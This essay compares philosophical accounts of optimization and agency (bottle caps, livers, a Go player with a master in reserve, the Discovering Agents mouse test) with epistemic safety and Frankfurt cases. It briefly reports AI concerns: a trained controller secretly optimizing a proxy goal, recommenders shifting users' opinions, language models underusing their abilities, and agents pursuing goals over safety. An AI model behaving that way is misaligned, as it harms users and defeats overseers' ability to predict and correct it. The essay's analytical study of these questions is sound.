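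The proposer wanted to prevent this by penalizing complicated descriptions. Most people find "keeps its owner healthy" much simpler than a list of chemical functions, but a medical scientist finds the list fairly simple too, and the list is more accurate. The liver's goal would then depend on how much the person describing it knows about medicine. Filan hoped instead to use the idea of a natural subgoal. Digestion, for instance, is necessary for staying alive to earn money. Since "subgoal" is a term from computing, he thought it might lead to a more computational account of optimization, but he did not work one out.

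### Flint's answer to both cases

Flint discusses both examples in the essay that introduced optimizing systems. For the cap, he takes the system to be the bottle, the cap and the water. The target set contains every arrangement with all the water inside the bottle. The basin of attraction contains the same arrangements, because water that is already outside has no tendency to go back in. The definition requires the target set to be smaller than the basin, so the capped bottle is not an optimizing system and merely stays as it is, as a rock on a beach stays in one piece.

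Flint adds that the system isn't robust, since moving a single water molecule outside the bottle would take the system out of the target set permanently. He notes that this restates the first point.

Oddly, then, taking the cap off can produce something more like an optimizing system. In a dry room, an open bottle ends up empty however much water it held, and if somebody tops it up, it dries out again. Flint could reply that the vapour has spread into far more possible arrangements. That requires counting the positions of all the molecules and not just the amount of water left, so his verdict on bottles depends on the choice of variables, as it did with the iron bar.

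Flint's treatment of the liver is more radical. His system is a person trying to make money, together with the whole economy. Its basin contains the states in which the person is healthy and wants money, and its target set contains those in which the bank balance is high. This is an optimizing system because the person can overcome many obstacles. It wouldn't work without the liver. Flint thinks that once we know this, there is nothing more to find out about whether the liver does the optimizing.

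He compares this to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is a car's true "engine of locomotion". Such questions assume that one part alone must be responsible for what the whole does. He recommends dropping the concept of an optimizer in these cases and asking only whether the whole system is an optimizing system.

This advice works for a tree, which has no separate part that makes it grow. But some systems score high on Flint's own measure of duality, and he treats the robot as the part that optimizes the ball's position. If we can say this of the robot, it is reasonable to ask about other parts. In a car, for example, the engine is a better candidate than the ashtray for the part that drives it.

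Filan also asked a narrower question, whether the liver optimizes *income*, and he thinks the answer is clearly no. Flint's proposal gives us no way to say this, because it lets us say only that the whole system tends towards a high bank balance and that the liver is a necessary part of it. An epistemologist who took the same approach to Morris, the visitor who shared the credit for his true belief with a passer-by, could say that the pair had succeeded but not that Morris knew where the tower was.

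### Finding the optimizer by damaging it

Flint observes that a system with a separate optimizing part may recover well from changes to the object that part works on but badly from changes to the part itself, as with the ball and the robot. This suggests we can answer his question after all by calling a part the optimizer if damaging it stops the system from reaching its target.

Altair's *Optimizer*, a page in Dovetail's notes, gives a more careful version. If two states of a system differ only in one region, and the system optimizes from one state but not the other, this is good evidence that we can attribute the optimization to that region. Altair adds that the region may stop being an optimizer if we move it or change its surroundings, and that we can measure its robustness by how much change in its surroundings it can withstand. Similarly, a competent driver on black ice is no longer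 in the situation her competence requires.

Altair doubts that the test is sufficient, because changing several regions together may have a different effect from changing each alone. For example, a wine cabinet could be wired to two switches, like a light on a staircase, so that when it is off, flipping either switch starts it but flipping both leaves it off. The test attributes the cooling to each switch separately but not to the two together, and neither switch seems to be what keeps the wine cool.

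The test can also miss a real optimizer. A reader of Flint's essay who at first liked the idea pointed out that a well-built AI should keep working if one of its servers fails or some data on a hard drive becomes corrupted. The test would therefore not identify any of these parts as the optimizer, although the AI as a whole would be a very capable one. The reader concluded that fragility is a useful rule of thumb but not a reliable definition.

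The damage test would count the whole set of servers as an optimizer, since destroying all of them would stop the AI. But it would also count the AI's power supply, for the same reason, and Filan's liver, since destroying it would stop him from earning money. Asking what would happen if a part were damaged is very close to asking what would happen if it were absent or scrambled, so the test brings back the definition that the liver example was meant to refute.

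Flint's idea of retargetability suggests a more discriminating test, which is to look for a part where a small change would *redirect* the system instead of stopping it. The robot's memory is such a part. Some small change to a person's brain might make them seek fame instead of money, but most changes to the liver would make them ill. This test seems to pick out the robot and the brain but not the liver or the power supply.

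This test also has gaps. Liver disease might lead someone to stop chasing money and start looking after their health, so a change to the liver would have redirected them. Warming a thermostat's sensor changes the temperature at which the room settles, though we would not usually call the sensor the optimizer. Even so, this test is more useful here than the damage test, because it is meant to identify the part that determines where the system is going, not just the parts the system needs.

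### Recognizing an optimizer before running it

Filan wanted a definition of optimization partly so that people could avoid running dangerous optimizers to see what they do. Suppose programmers train a controller to earn a high score in some environment. Without their knowing, the controller might itself search for actions that do well by another measure, one that has so far correlated with the score. If they then used it in a different environment, it could steer the world towards a result that nobody wants. Filan therefore hoped for a definition that people could check by reading an algorithm.

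Flint's definition may be too broad for a useful safety check. *A new definition of optimizer* (2021) objects that the definition includes an unattended toaster, since the bread ends up toasted or burnt however we place it. It even includes an animal starving in a place without food, which tends towards having no body fat whatever its starting weight, although it is trying to do the opposite.

The article itself proposes that an optimizer performs well on some objective "for a reason that generalizes", meaning that an explanation of its success would also help us understand or build systems that succeed at many other kinds of tasks. Knowing how a toaster or a bottle cap works would be of little help in playing chess or running a factory.

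Like virtue epistemology, the proposal makes the reason for a success matter, but it requires something different from competence. An archer's hit can be apt even if her skill is useless for anything except archery. The article also concedes that the definition may not matter much in practice. An alien drone that took over planets by reflex alone would not be an optimizer, but it would be just as dangerous as one.

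In a later review of his 2018 essay, Filan still endorsed it. He said it expressed an idea that shapes his research, namely that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. But as far as he knew, nobody had found a definition that avoided his counterexamples and let people tell from a system's mechanism whether it was an optimizer.

*Defining optimization* points out that even an exact definition might be impossible to apply directly to a real system, so Dovetail is also looking for practical methods that use approximations. Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* still lists among its open questions how to tell whether a machine-learning system is, or contains, an optimizer.

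## A Go player with a master in reserve, and success that was doubly assured

A bottle cap and a liver can greatly affect things they don't optimize. Filan has also described the reverse case, in which something optimizes for a result that would be more likely without it. He adapted it from a debate about moral responsibility.

### Jones and Black

Philosophers used to agree widely that people aren't morally responsible for actions they could not have avoided. Frankfurt (1969) argues in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that this principle is false. In one of his examples, Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts only on his original decision. Frankfurt thinks Jones is as responsible as he would have been without the threat.

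One might object that Jones could still have defied the threat. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one of the two choices. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will make him choose it, by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible.

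Frankfurt argues that we could take Black out of the story without changing what happened or why. Black's presence can't excuse Jones if it doesn't help explain what Jones did. Frankfurt would replace the old principle with a weaker one, which excuses people who acted *only because* they had no alternative.

Alvarez argues in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'* that, given what it means to act, nothing could cause a person to perform an action he can't avoid performing. If she is right, Black might be able to move Jones's body but could not make him act. This objection doesn't affect Filan's version, in which the person in reserve would take over.

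### A player who lowers the chance of winning

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines that he is playing the board game Go and is fairly good at it. He works out what would happen after various moves and chooses those that make him more likely to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him. If Filan dies, vanishes or starts to play very badly, Shin will take over and play better than Filan would have.

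Suppose Filan's side has a 70% chance of winning if he plays and a 95% chance if Shin replaces him. Under the absence-or-scrambling definition, Filan optimizes for a win only if a win is much more likely with him than without him. The table shows how the result depends on who is in reserve.

| In reserve | Chance of winning with Filan | Chance without him | Difference made by Filan |
|---|---|---|---|
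| Nobody | 70% | about 0% | +70 points |
| A player as good as Filan | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Shin | 70% | 95% | −25 points |

Filan thinks the same way and plays the same moves in all three rows, but the comparison in the last row makes him look as if he were trying to lose.

Measuring optimization in bits doesn't help if the default is what would happen without the player. If random moves would win one game in 1,024, a win with nobody in reserve scores 10 bits. With Shin in reserve, the default chance of winning is 95%, so the same win scores only 0.07 bits.

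Removing Shin from both sides of the comparison would restore Filan's 70 points, but the comparison would then measure how well each of them could play, not which of them is winning the game. If we assessed Shin the same way, by removing Filan from both sides, Shin would score 95 points without having played a move.

### Whether the player has a different goal

A reader of Filan's essay replied that if the player's goal were for his side to win, not letting Shin play would be a shortcoming. The player might instead be optimizing for something else, such as having fun or winning by himself. If his goal is to win by himself, removing him lowers the chance of success from 70% to zero, so the definition gives the right result.

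This resembles the "fine-grained" response to Frankfurt that Capes and Swenson (2017) defend in *Frankfurt Cases*. Jones could not have avoided performing the action, but he could have avoided performing it *on his own*, and perhaps he is responsible only for performing it on his own.

If we can choose goals this freely, we can describe anyone as optimizing for exactly what they do. The reader therefore allows only simple goals. This seems to work for a player who knows that Shin is there and keeps his seat anyway, but Filan doesn't know this. If he is playing for a team and would gladly have given up his seat, he is trying to win for the team, and his only mistake is about who is available.

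The reader acknowledges this problem and illustrates it with a woman called Alice, who has lived all her life in a room with one button. People outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it destroys them. Alice loves paintings and presses it regularly. If we inferred her goal from the results, we would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings.

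The reader suggests considering all the situations Alice could be in. In most of those where someone has evidence this good, the button creates paintings. But we have to decide whose probabilities to use. If we use the same probabilities for everybody, people who start from different beliefs will look foolish. If we use Alice's own, we first have to find out what they are, which the reader considers the central difficulty. So even if we attribute a different goal to the agent, we still have to look at how the agent sees the situation.

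### What Flint's definition says about the game

Filan thinks that Flint's definition handles his example correctly, though perhaps only if his opponent is weaker than he is. The definition counts the whole arrangement of board, opponent, Filan and Shin as an optimizing system, because the arrangement tends towards a win for Filan's side from many positions, and would even if Filan fainted. Shin's presence makes the system more robust.

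But we can't tell from the definition which of them is winning the game. We could draw a smaller boundary that leaves Shin out. Filan, the board and a weaker opponent would then tend towards a win for Filan. With a stronger opponent they would tend towards a loss, although Filan would be trying just as hard.

The tests for finding the optimizing part of a system don't identify Filan either. Damaging him doesn't stop his side from winning. Redirecting him doesn't change the result much, because if he wanted to lose and played badly, Shin would take over. To see that Filan is producing the win, we have to look at who is choosing the moves in the actual game. This agrees with Filan's view that agency is a fact about how a system works.

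### Knowledge with someone in reserve

In *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases*, Comesaña discusses similar cases about knowledge. One, from Robert Nozick, is a problem for his own sensitivity condition. A grandmother sees her grandson and can tell that he is well. If he had been ill, his parents would have hidden this from her, and she would still have believed that he was well. So her belief is not sensitive, but she clearly knows that he is well.

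Nozick's solution was to hold her method fixed. If her grandson had been ill, she would not have believed *by looking at him* that he was well. Comesaña regards the example as a reason for this repair rather than a true counterpart of Frankfurt's case.

Linda Zagzebski's case of a wine taster is harder to deal with. The taster is very good at recognising a 1994 Château Margaux. Someone has put a device in her head that would make her believe the next wine is a 1994, whatever it is. The wine is a 1994, she recognises it in the normal way, and the device does nothing. Zagzebski and Comesaña agree that she knows what she is drinking.

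Comesaña points out that the effect on Nozick's theory depends on how the device works. If it would have overruled her judgement without changing the taste, she would not have formed her belief on the same basis, so the repaired condition allows her to know. But if it would have made another wine taste like a 1994, the basis would have been the same, so the belief fails even the repaired condition.

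Other philosophers have tried to show that knowledge doesn't require safety. Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, discusses three of their cases:

- Rohrbaugh and Neta (2004), in *Luminosity and the safety of knowledge*, describe a man who drinks a glass of pure water and believes that it is pure. The woman next to him has just won a lottery. If she had lost, she would have put a tasteless toxin in his glass.
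- In a 2005 case of Comesaña's, a guest asks Judy the way to a Halloween party, and she correctly sends him down the left-hand road. The host has told her to say the same to Michael but then to phone, so that he can move the party elsewhere. The guest had seriously considered coming disguised as Michael.
- In Kelp's 2009 case, a demon wants Bertrand Russell to believe that it is 8:22 when he comes downstairs and looks at the clock. If Russell comes at any other time, the demon will set the clock to 8:22. Russell happens to come at 8:22, so the demon leaves the clock alone, and it is working perfectly.

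All three people seem to know, although each could easily have been wrong. These cases differ from the Go game because Shin would have made a win more likely, whereas the demon would have ensured that Russell held his belief but not that it was true.

A closer counterpart to the Go game is a case in which a man reads a working thermometer while Temp's helper stands by to adjust the room's temperature only if the thermometer breaks. The man knows the temperature, and his belief is safe. But it would also have been safe with a broken thermometer, so we can't tell from its safety whether he is right because of the thermometer or the helper.

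### Replies on behalf of safety

Bogardus thinks the three cases fail because the danger had passed before anyone formed the belief. He compares them to the case of a man who finds his gas mask just before poisonous gas fills the room. The man was in great danger a minute earlier, but he is safe when he breathes in. Similarly, once the guest had decided against the disguise, he could rely on Judy.

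It is unclear whether this reply still excludes Henry, who is looking at the only real barn in a district full of façades. He is already looking at the real barn when he forms his belief, so one could say that his danger has passed too. Bogardus could answer that the façades are still there and that Henry might look at one next.

Bogardus nevertheless rejects the safety condition because of a case of his own. Smith reads the world's most accurate clock at 8:22. A radioactive substance beside the clock could decay at any moment and freeze the display at 8:22. The substance has not decayed yet, so the clock is still working. Bogardus concludes that Smith knows the time, although she is at risk of error at the moment she forms her belief.

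Broncano-Berrocal defended safety against this case, and Bogardus and Marxen (2013), in *Yes, Safety is in Danger*, replied with four objections. A common defence is to hold more of the method fixed. If Russell's method is reading a *working* clock, it doesn't matter that the demon might have stopped the clock.

Mortini (2022), in *A new solution to the safety dilemma*, objects that we could equally describe Henry's method as seeing a *real* barn. Looking at a façade would then be a different method, and Henry's belief would be safe. This is one side of what Kelp calls the safety dilemma. A safety condition has to be strict enough to exclude Henry but loose enough to include Russell.

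Pritchard avoids the dilemma by denying that Russell knows. Faria (2020) takes the same view in *Is epistemic safety threatened by Frankfurt cases?*, using a version in which Mary comes down at 8:20. Faria argues that her clock is no better than a stopped one, because it would have shown 8:20 whenever she came down. Kelp replies that the clock is working, and changes the case so that the demon interferes only if Mary comes down before 8:20. Faria still denies that she knows, because of the risk of error.

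Faria counts a belief as at risk if it is false in at least half of the nearby worlds in which the person holds it on the same basis. If Mary could easily have come down at any minute from 8:15 to 8:25, then in Kelp's revised case she would have believed that it was 8:20 at six of those eleven times. She would have been wrong at five of those six, so her belief is at risk.

But Mathema's broken calculator gave us a reason to count every belief that the same method would have produced. If we count them all, Mary would have been wrong at only five of eleven times, less than half. Faria's threshold is also too generous to Lottie, since her ticket loses in nearly every nearby world. So it would be hard to use this definition of risk both to deny that Mary knows and to explain what is wrong in other cases.

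Mortini instead proposes holding fixed both the person's method and their surroundings. Henry's district contains façades, so he could go wrong without any change to it, but Russell could go wrong only if the demon changed the clock. This gives the usual verdict in both cases, but it depends on how we describe the surroundings. A demon watching the clock, ready to stop it, seems as much a part of Russell's surroundings as an unseen façade is of Henry's. Mortini concedes that an environment is hard to define precisely, and that we may sometimes have to decide whether the person knows before we can say what their environment is.

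Comesaña instead suggests that knowledge, like responsibility, may depend on the actual sequence of events, so that a demon who does nothing is irrelevant. What would have happened still matters, though. Whether a belief came from a competence is a fact about the actual sequence, but a competence is a disposition, and dispositions concern what would happen in other circumstances.

### A fragile glass that would not break

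Lewis's styrofoam dish would break if struck, although it isn't fragile. The philosopher C. B. Martin showed that the opposite can also happen. Suppose a sorcerer protects a fragile glass by standing ready to make it sturdy as soon as something strikes it. The glass is fragile, but it wouldn't break if struck.

Martin called such interfering factors *finks*. *Unfinkable dispositions* gives a more ordinary example, in which someone is determined to douse a flammable object with water as soon as a flame touches it. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* considers a fink that works in reverse, where a thing lacks a disposition but would gain it as soon as anyone tested for it.

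Russell's clock has a disposition to show the correct time, and the demon is a fink. The clock was accurate even though it would not have shown 8:19 if Russell had looked at 8:19, because the demon would have interfered.

*Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* explains that the sorcerer would have to change the internal property that makes the glass break, which philosophers call the disposition's *causal basis*. Lewis's solution is roughly to ask what would happen if the object kept this property during the test. The glass would then break, and the clock would show 8:19.

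This gives safety theorists a reason to hold the clock's mechanism fixed without also holding the barn fixed. A façade would fool Henry without changing how his eyes work. But the same repair doesn't help with the glass of water, because the toxin would have changed the water and not the man's senses. Mortini gives a similar case in which a flatmate would have replaced a bowl of grapes with fake ones. Finks therefore explain why the clock stays accurate despite the demon's threat, but not why the drinker knows and Henry doesn't.

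Shin would spoil a test of Filan's ability much as a fink would, though he is not strictly a fink, because he would replace Filan without changing that ability. Suppose we want to know whether Filan can recover from a bad position. If he got into one by playing badly, Shin would take his seat before he could recover, even if Filan was capable of recovering.

We could measure Filan's skill by sending Shin out of the room and letting Filan play many games. If he won 70% of them, we would know how good he was, but not whether he or Shin had won the original game. If Shin had taken over that game after fifty moves and won, the win would have been Shin's, even though Filan would have been just as skilled.

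## A mouse on ice, and agency defined by what would have adapted

If the referee of Filan's Go game announced that the player with less territory would win, Filan would play differently, and so would Shin if he took over. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose defining an agent by this kind of response, as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently.

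"Discovering Agents" contrasts agents with things that do well by accident. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its price to maximize profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

The man who always presses button 7 is like the rock, because he would press it however the wall was wired. The woman with the list would press a different button if someone rewired the wall and gave her a new list. She needs the new list because the test is about what a system would do if it were aware of the change. If someone rewired the wall secretly, she would fail, but that wouldn't show that she had no aim.

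### Looking for cheese

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If it chooses left, its chance is 30%.

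An experimenter can change the ice, the cheese or both.

| *p* (goes where it chose) | *q* (cheese on the right) | Chance if it chooses left | Chance if it chooses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |

The mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese are ordinary variables, which take a value in each trial. Kenton and colleagues give each of them a *mechanism*, which determines how it depends on the others. The mechanism for position is *p*, the one for getting the cheese is *q*, and the one for the choice is the mouse's policy. When the experimenter changes a mechanism, the new setting stays in place for many trials so that the mouse has time to learn. Pushing the mouse once would change its position but not its policy.

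The procedure for finding agents has four steps:

1. Change one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and draw an arrow from it to any mechanism that responds. The mouse's policy responds to both *p* and *q*, so it gets an arrow from each.
2. Check whether the response continues when the variable at the start of the arrow no longer affects anything else. If the mouse's position made no difference to its chance of cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice, so its position matters to it only as a means. The cheese passes this check because nothing else in the model depends on it.
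3. Check whether the response stops when the variable at the end of the arrow no longer affects anything. If the mouse's choice made no difference to where it went, it would stop adapting to the cheese. It was therefore adapting for the sake of a result.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, mark the variable at its start as a goal and the variable at its end as a decision.

Here the goal is getting the cheese, the decision is the mouse's choice, and the mouse's position is neither. In a plain chain of causes, where no mechanism responds to another, the procedure finds no agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure is correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally. It might therefore fail to detect a real mouse that learned badly.

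The test can also distinguish a goal from a side effect. A system that recommends videos may change its users' opinions by accident, or because doing so earns it more clicks. The influence is goal-directed if the system would have recommended different videos had people's opinions responded differently. Some researchers had hoped to prevent such influence by making the system aim at the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually fit such a model to data from past users. Its predictions, and so the system's policy, will depend on how people react to what they watch.

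### A bottle cap, a wine cabinet and a ball

A bottle cap fails the test, because if the neck of the bottle were wider, the cap would stay the same size and the water would leak. But its designer would have made a wider cap, so the cap *together with the process that created it* counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about a thermostat.

By this definition the wine cabinet, like the cellar, is not an agent, and its apparent purpose comes from the people who designed it. If someone rewired its compressor to heat the wine, the thermostat would still switch the compressor on whenever the wine was too warm.

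The test gives the answer Filan wanted about his liver. If a clinic offered a fortune to anyone with liver disease, his liver would keep working normally. Including the process that created the liver doesn't change the answer, because evolution responded to what helped his ancestors survive and reproduce, not to what would make him rich. Kenton and colleagues complain that Flint's definition, by contrast, does not identify which part of an optimizing system is the agent. They add that it is hard to find that part using retargetability, because changing almost any variable changes the outcome.

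The ball in the valley is a harder case. If someone installs a lift at the bottom that carries everything to the top of the hill, the ball still rolls into it, which looks like a failure to adapt. But if someone reshapes the valley so that its lowest point is further west, the ball comes to rest further west. In a model with only the ball's resting place and its height, the resting place responds to a change in how height depends on place. This response stops on flat ground, where place no longer affects height. The ball then passes both checks, as if it had decided where to rest in order to be low.

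If we add the slope to the model as a separate variable, the ball has the same policy in every valley, which is to roll down whatever slope is under it. Kenton and colleagues exclude such false alarms by assuming that only decisions respond in this way, but to check that assumption we would need to know which variables are decisions before running the procedure.

Gradient descent, the method that found √2, raises the same problem. If we replace the curve it descends with (x² − 3)², it reaches √3 instead. A reader in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* asked whether gradient descent was therefore an agent. Another participant agreed that this made sense under the definition, but thought it was far from how people ordinarily use the word.

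Kenton and colleagues similarly count the process of training an AI system with rewards as an agent, but not, in general, the trained system, because its policy no longer changes. A trained system that could read about a change in the rules and respond to it would presumably count as an agent by itself.

A forum post by zac_kenton (2022), also called *Discovering Agents*, summarized the paper. In response, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant fights because it somehow represents the aim of saving its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world. It inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers.

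Everitt suggested the name "proper agents" for systems that can adapt without going back to the process that made them. Humans would qualify, but ants probably wouldn't fully. Restricting the definition to proper agents would bring it closer to Sosa's idea of competence as something located in the agent rather than in its maker.

### Which variables to include

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure's results depend on which variables we include. They illustrate this with the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its reading is correct.

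| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three answers are reasonable, because the designer chose a blueprint to get a certain thermometer and wanted that thermometer to give correct readings.

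A bigger problem is that the procedure merges agents who share a goal. If a person and a robot work towards the same result, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It would presumably do the same with Filan and Shin, who both want the same side to win, so we couldn't use it to determine which of them won the game.

Roman Leventov objected, in a reply to the LessWrong version of *Discovering Agents*, that the line between ordinary variables and mechanisms is arbitrary. People can also change their policy after a single event, so a change in one trial may not leave their policy unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues make the related complaint that one can describe the mouse's situation with or without separate mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent only if the description includes them.

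Everitt said in the LessWrong discussion that the procedure is valuable mainly because someone could run the experiment in principle, which helps make informal arguments precise. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition under the name "functional agency", which concerns what a system does, not what it experiences.

### How much a goal helps prediction

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which scores a system by how far supposing a goal improves our predictions, comes in degrees and does not need separate mechanisms. In symbols, the score of a policy π is

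max*ₘ* E[ Σ ( log₂ *m*(*d* | *s*) − log₂ (1/*n*) ) ].

Here *d* is a choice, *s* is what the system observes before making it, and *n* is the number of options. The sum covers all the system's choices, and E is the average over its actual behavior under π. The letter *m* stands for an imaginary pursuer of the goal that behaves as randomly as it can while still reaching a given level of success. There is one for each level, and we use the one that best predicts the system's behavior, so a system doesn't have to be good at pursuing a goal to get a positive score.

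The table shows how the score of 0.28 bits is calculated for a mouse that can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time.

| Chance that the imaginary mouse goes towards the cheese | Average gain in prediction, in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.21 |
| 100% | −∞ |

The last row is infinitely bad because it treats as impossible something the mouse does a fifth of the time. The best prediction is 80%. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.19 instead of 0.28.)

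MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score stays the same if we measure the goal in different units, and that it is zero for any goal the system can't affect. A farmer who wants rain scores zero for that goal, however much he wants it, because none of his choices change the weather.

They tried the measure on a simulated player that crosses a windy 4-by-10 grid beside a cliff. The player's score fell towards zero as they made more of its moves random. They then tested the best possible player for goals of one, two, three and four squares, and the scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 (each unit is about 1.44 bits). Many policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence that the player is aiming at it.

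When a small neural network was used to find whatever goal best predicted the player's moves, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The player always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked just as strongly directed at those squares.

The measure still depends on which variables we choose. Any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so measuring how strongly a language model aims to produce the text it produces would be pointless. The measure also covers only the circumstances in which we observe the system. The man who always presses button 7 scores 20 bits as long as the wiring stays the same. MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying their measure after changes like those in the mouse experiment, which would show that he doesn't adapt, but they leave this to future work.

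### Having an ability and using it

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may have poor eyesight, or it may not be trying very hard. The predictive measure gives the same score either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two explanations for the AI systems behind chatbots. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

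(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

In the simplest of the four main tasks, the model is given three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the highest tower it can from two of them. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but the readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.8 cm for one reading and 0.2 cm for the average of sixteen.

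To find out how well a model could do, Everitt and colleagues first asked it to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always used the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers 18 cm and the model's towers 17 cm, the model would score (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 by building as well as its measurements allow.

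Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third task, the model also had to build the towers, while the program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages. The last task combined all of this with measuring.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all now old, in March and April 2025. None reached full goal-directedness on the two tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that their shortfall might be due to chance. Every model took fewer readings per block when it had to build something afterwards than when measuring was its only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but took no more and built a poor pair of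 towers.

Goal-directedness turned out to be different from success. No model performed perfectly on the task with random interference, but the same two models scored very high for goal-directedness on it because they built about as well as they could. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when building was their only task, but did no better than the others on the whole task, so their scores were lower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though they still fell far short of what it could build. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

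In the logs, the models nearly always had the right idea of how to proceed, so an inability to see how to combine their skills probably doesn't explain their poor results. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, so the length of the task was not the main cause either. But training may have given a model other goals, such as finishing quickly, and it could be pursuing one of those competently instead of the goal in its instructions.

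Sosa's distinctions allow for this kind of failure. A skilled archer who doesn't bother to aim still has her competence, but her shot is not adroit. Her competence concerns what she would achieve if she tried, so she has it no matter how hard she is actually trying.

AI agents can also pursue an assigned goal too single-mindedly. *Just Do It!?* (2025) reports that agents operating computers showed "blind goal-directedness" in an average of 80.8% of test cases, putting the goal before feasibility, safety and reliability.

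*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) returns to the problem that an agent may fail because it lacks ability, not because it lacks a goal. The researchers first tested what an agent could do and then altered its surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard, but irrelevant things that resembled a goal affected its behaviour. To avoid relying on behaviour alone, the researchers also looked for information about the goal in the agent's internal activity.

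### Whether agency depends on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can determine whether a system is an agent without first choosing a frame of reference. They start from four conditions for agency and argue that each involves a choice:

- An agent has a boundary. If a person is using a stick, we can count the stick as part of the agent or as part of its surroundings.
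- An agent is the source of its own actions. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can test this, but only after we have chosen the variables.
- An agent has a goal. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. We need some further principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless.
- An agent adapts. A fixed rule may give different outputs for different inputs, so we can describe a system that follows it as constantly adapting or as never changing.

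Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching a system's behaviour or by looking inside it.

Agency need not be a matter of opinion just because it depends on a frame. A train's speed also depends on a frame, but we can still get it wrong after choosing to measure it relative to the track. Likewise, after choosing the three variables for the mouse, we still need an experiment to find out whether the mouse adapts.

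Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of frame arbitrary. That claim doesn't fit the thermometer very well, since each choice of variables there answered a different, sensible question. It fits the ball better, because two descriptions of the same valley gave opposite answers to the same question. One principle they mention is to prefer the frame that best predicts or explains what happens. This would probably count against treating the ball as an agent, because we can predict its whole path from the slope, but only its stopping point from its supposed goal of being low.

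## The same tests applied to knowledge and to optimization

Whether a ball in a valley counts as an agent may depend on how we describe the valley. But we can ask three simpler questions about the ball, and ask them equally well about a believer or an archer:

1. Did it succeed?
2. Would it still have succeeded if things had been somewhat different?
3. Whose doing was the success?

The safety condition and Flint's definition of an optimizing system concern the second question. Sosa's idea of apt belief and Filan's objection about the liver concern the third.

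Published work has rarely connected the two fields. Filan adapted a thought experiment about moral responsibility, and Goldman briefly considered whether an automatic door knows that something is coming, but neither applied the same tests to cases from both fields. The answers in the table are therefore an interpretation, and some of the people who invented the cases would dispute them.

| Case | Success? | Under variation? | Whose doing? |
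|---|---|---|---|
| Roddy sees a sheep-shaped object with a real sheep behind it | yes | no, the sheep could have wandered off | nobody's |
| One gust blows a skilled shot off course and another blows it back | yes | no, either gust could have been weaker | not the archer's |
| Henry sees the only real barn among façades | yes | no, he could have looked at a façade | Henry's |
| Morris asks a passer-by the way, and she knows it | yes | yes, asking a local usually works | his and hers together |
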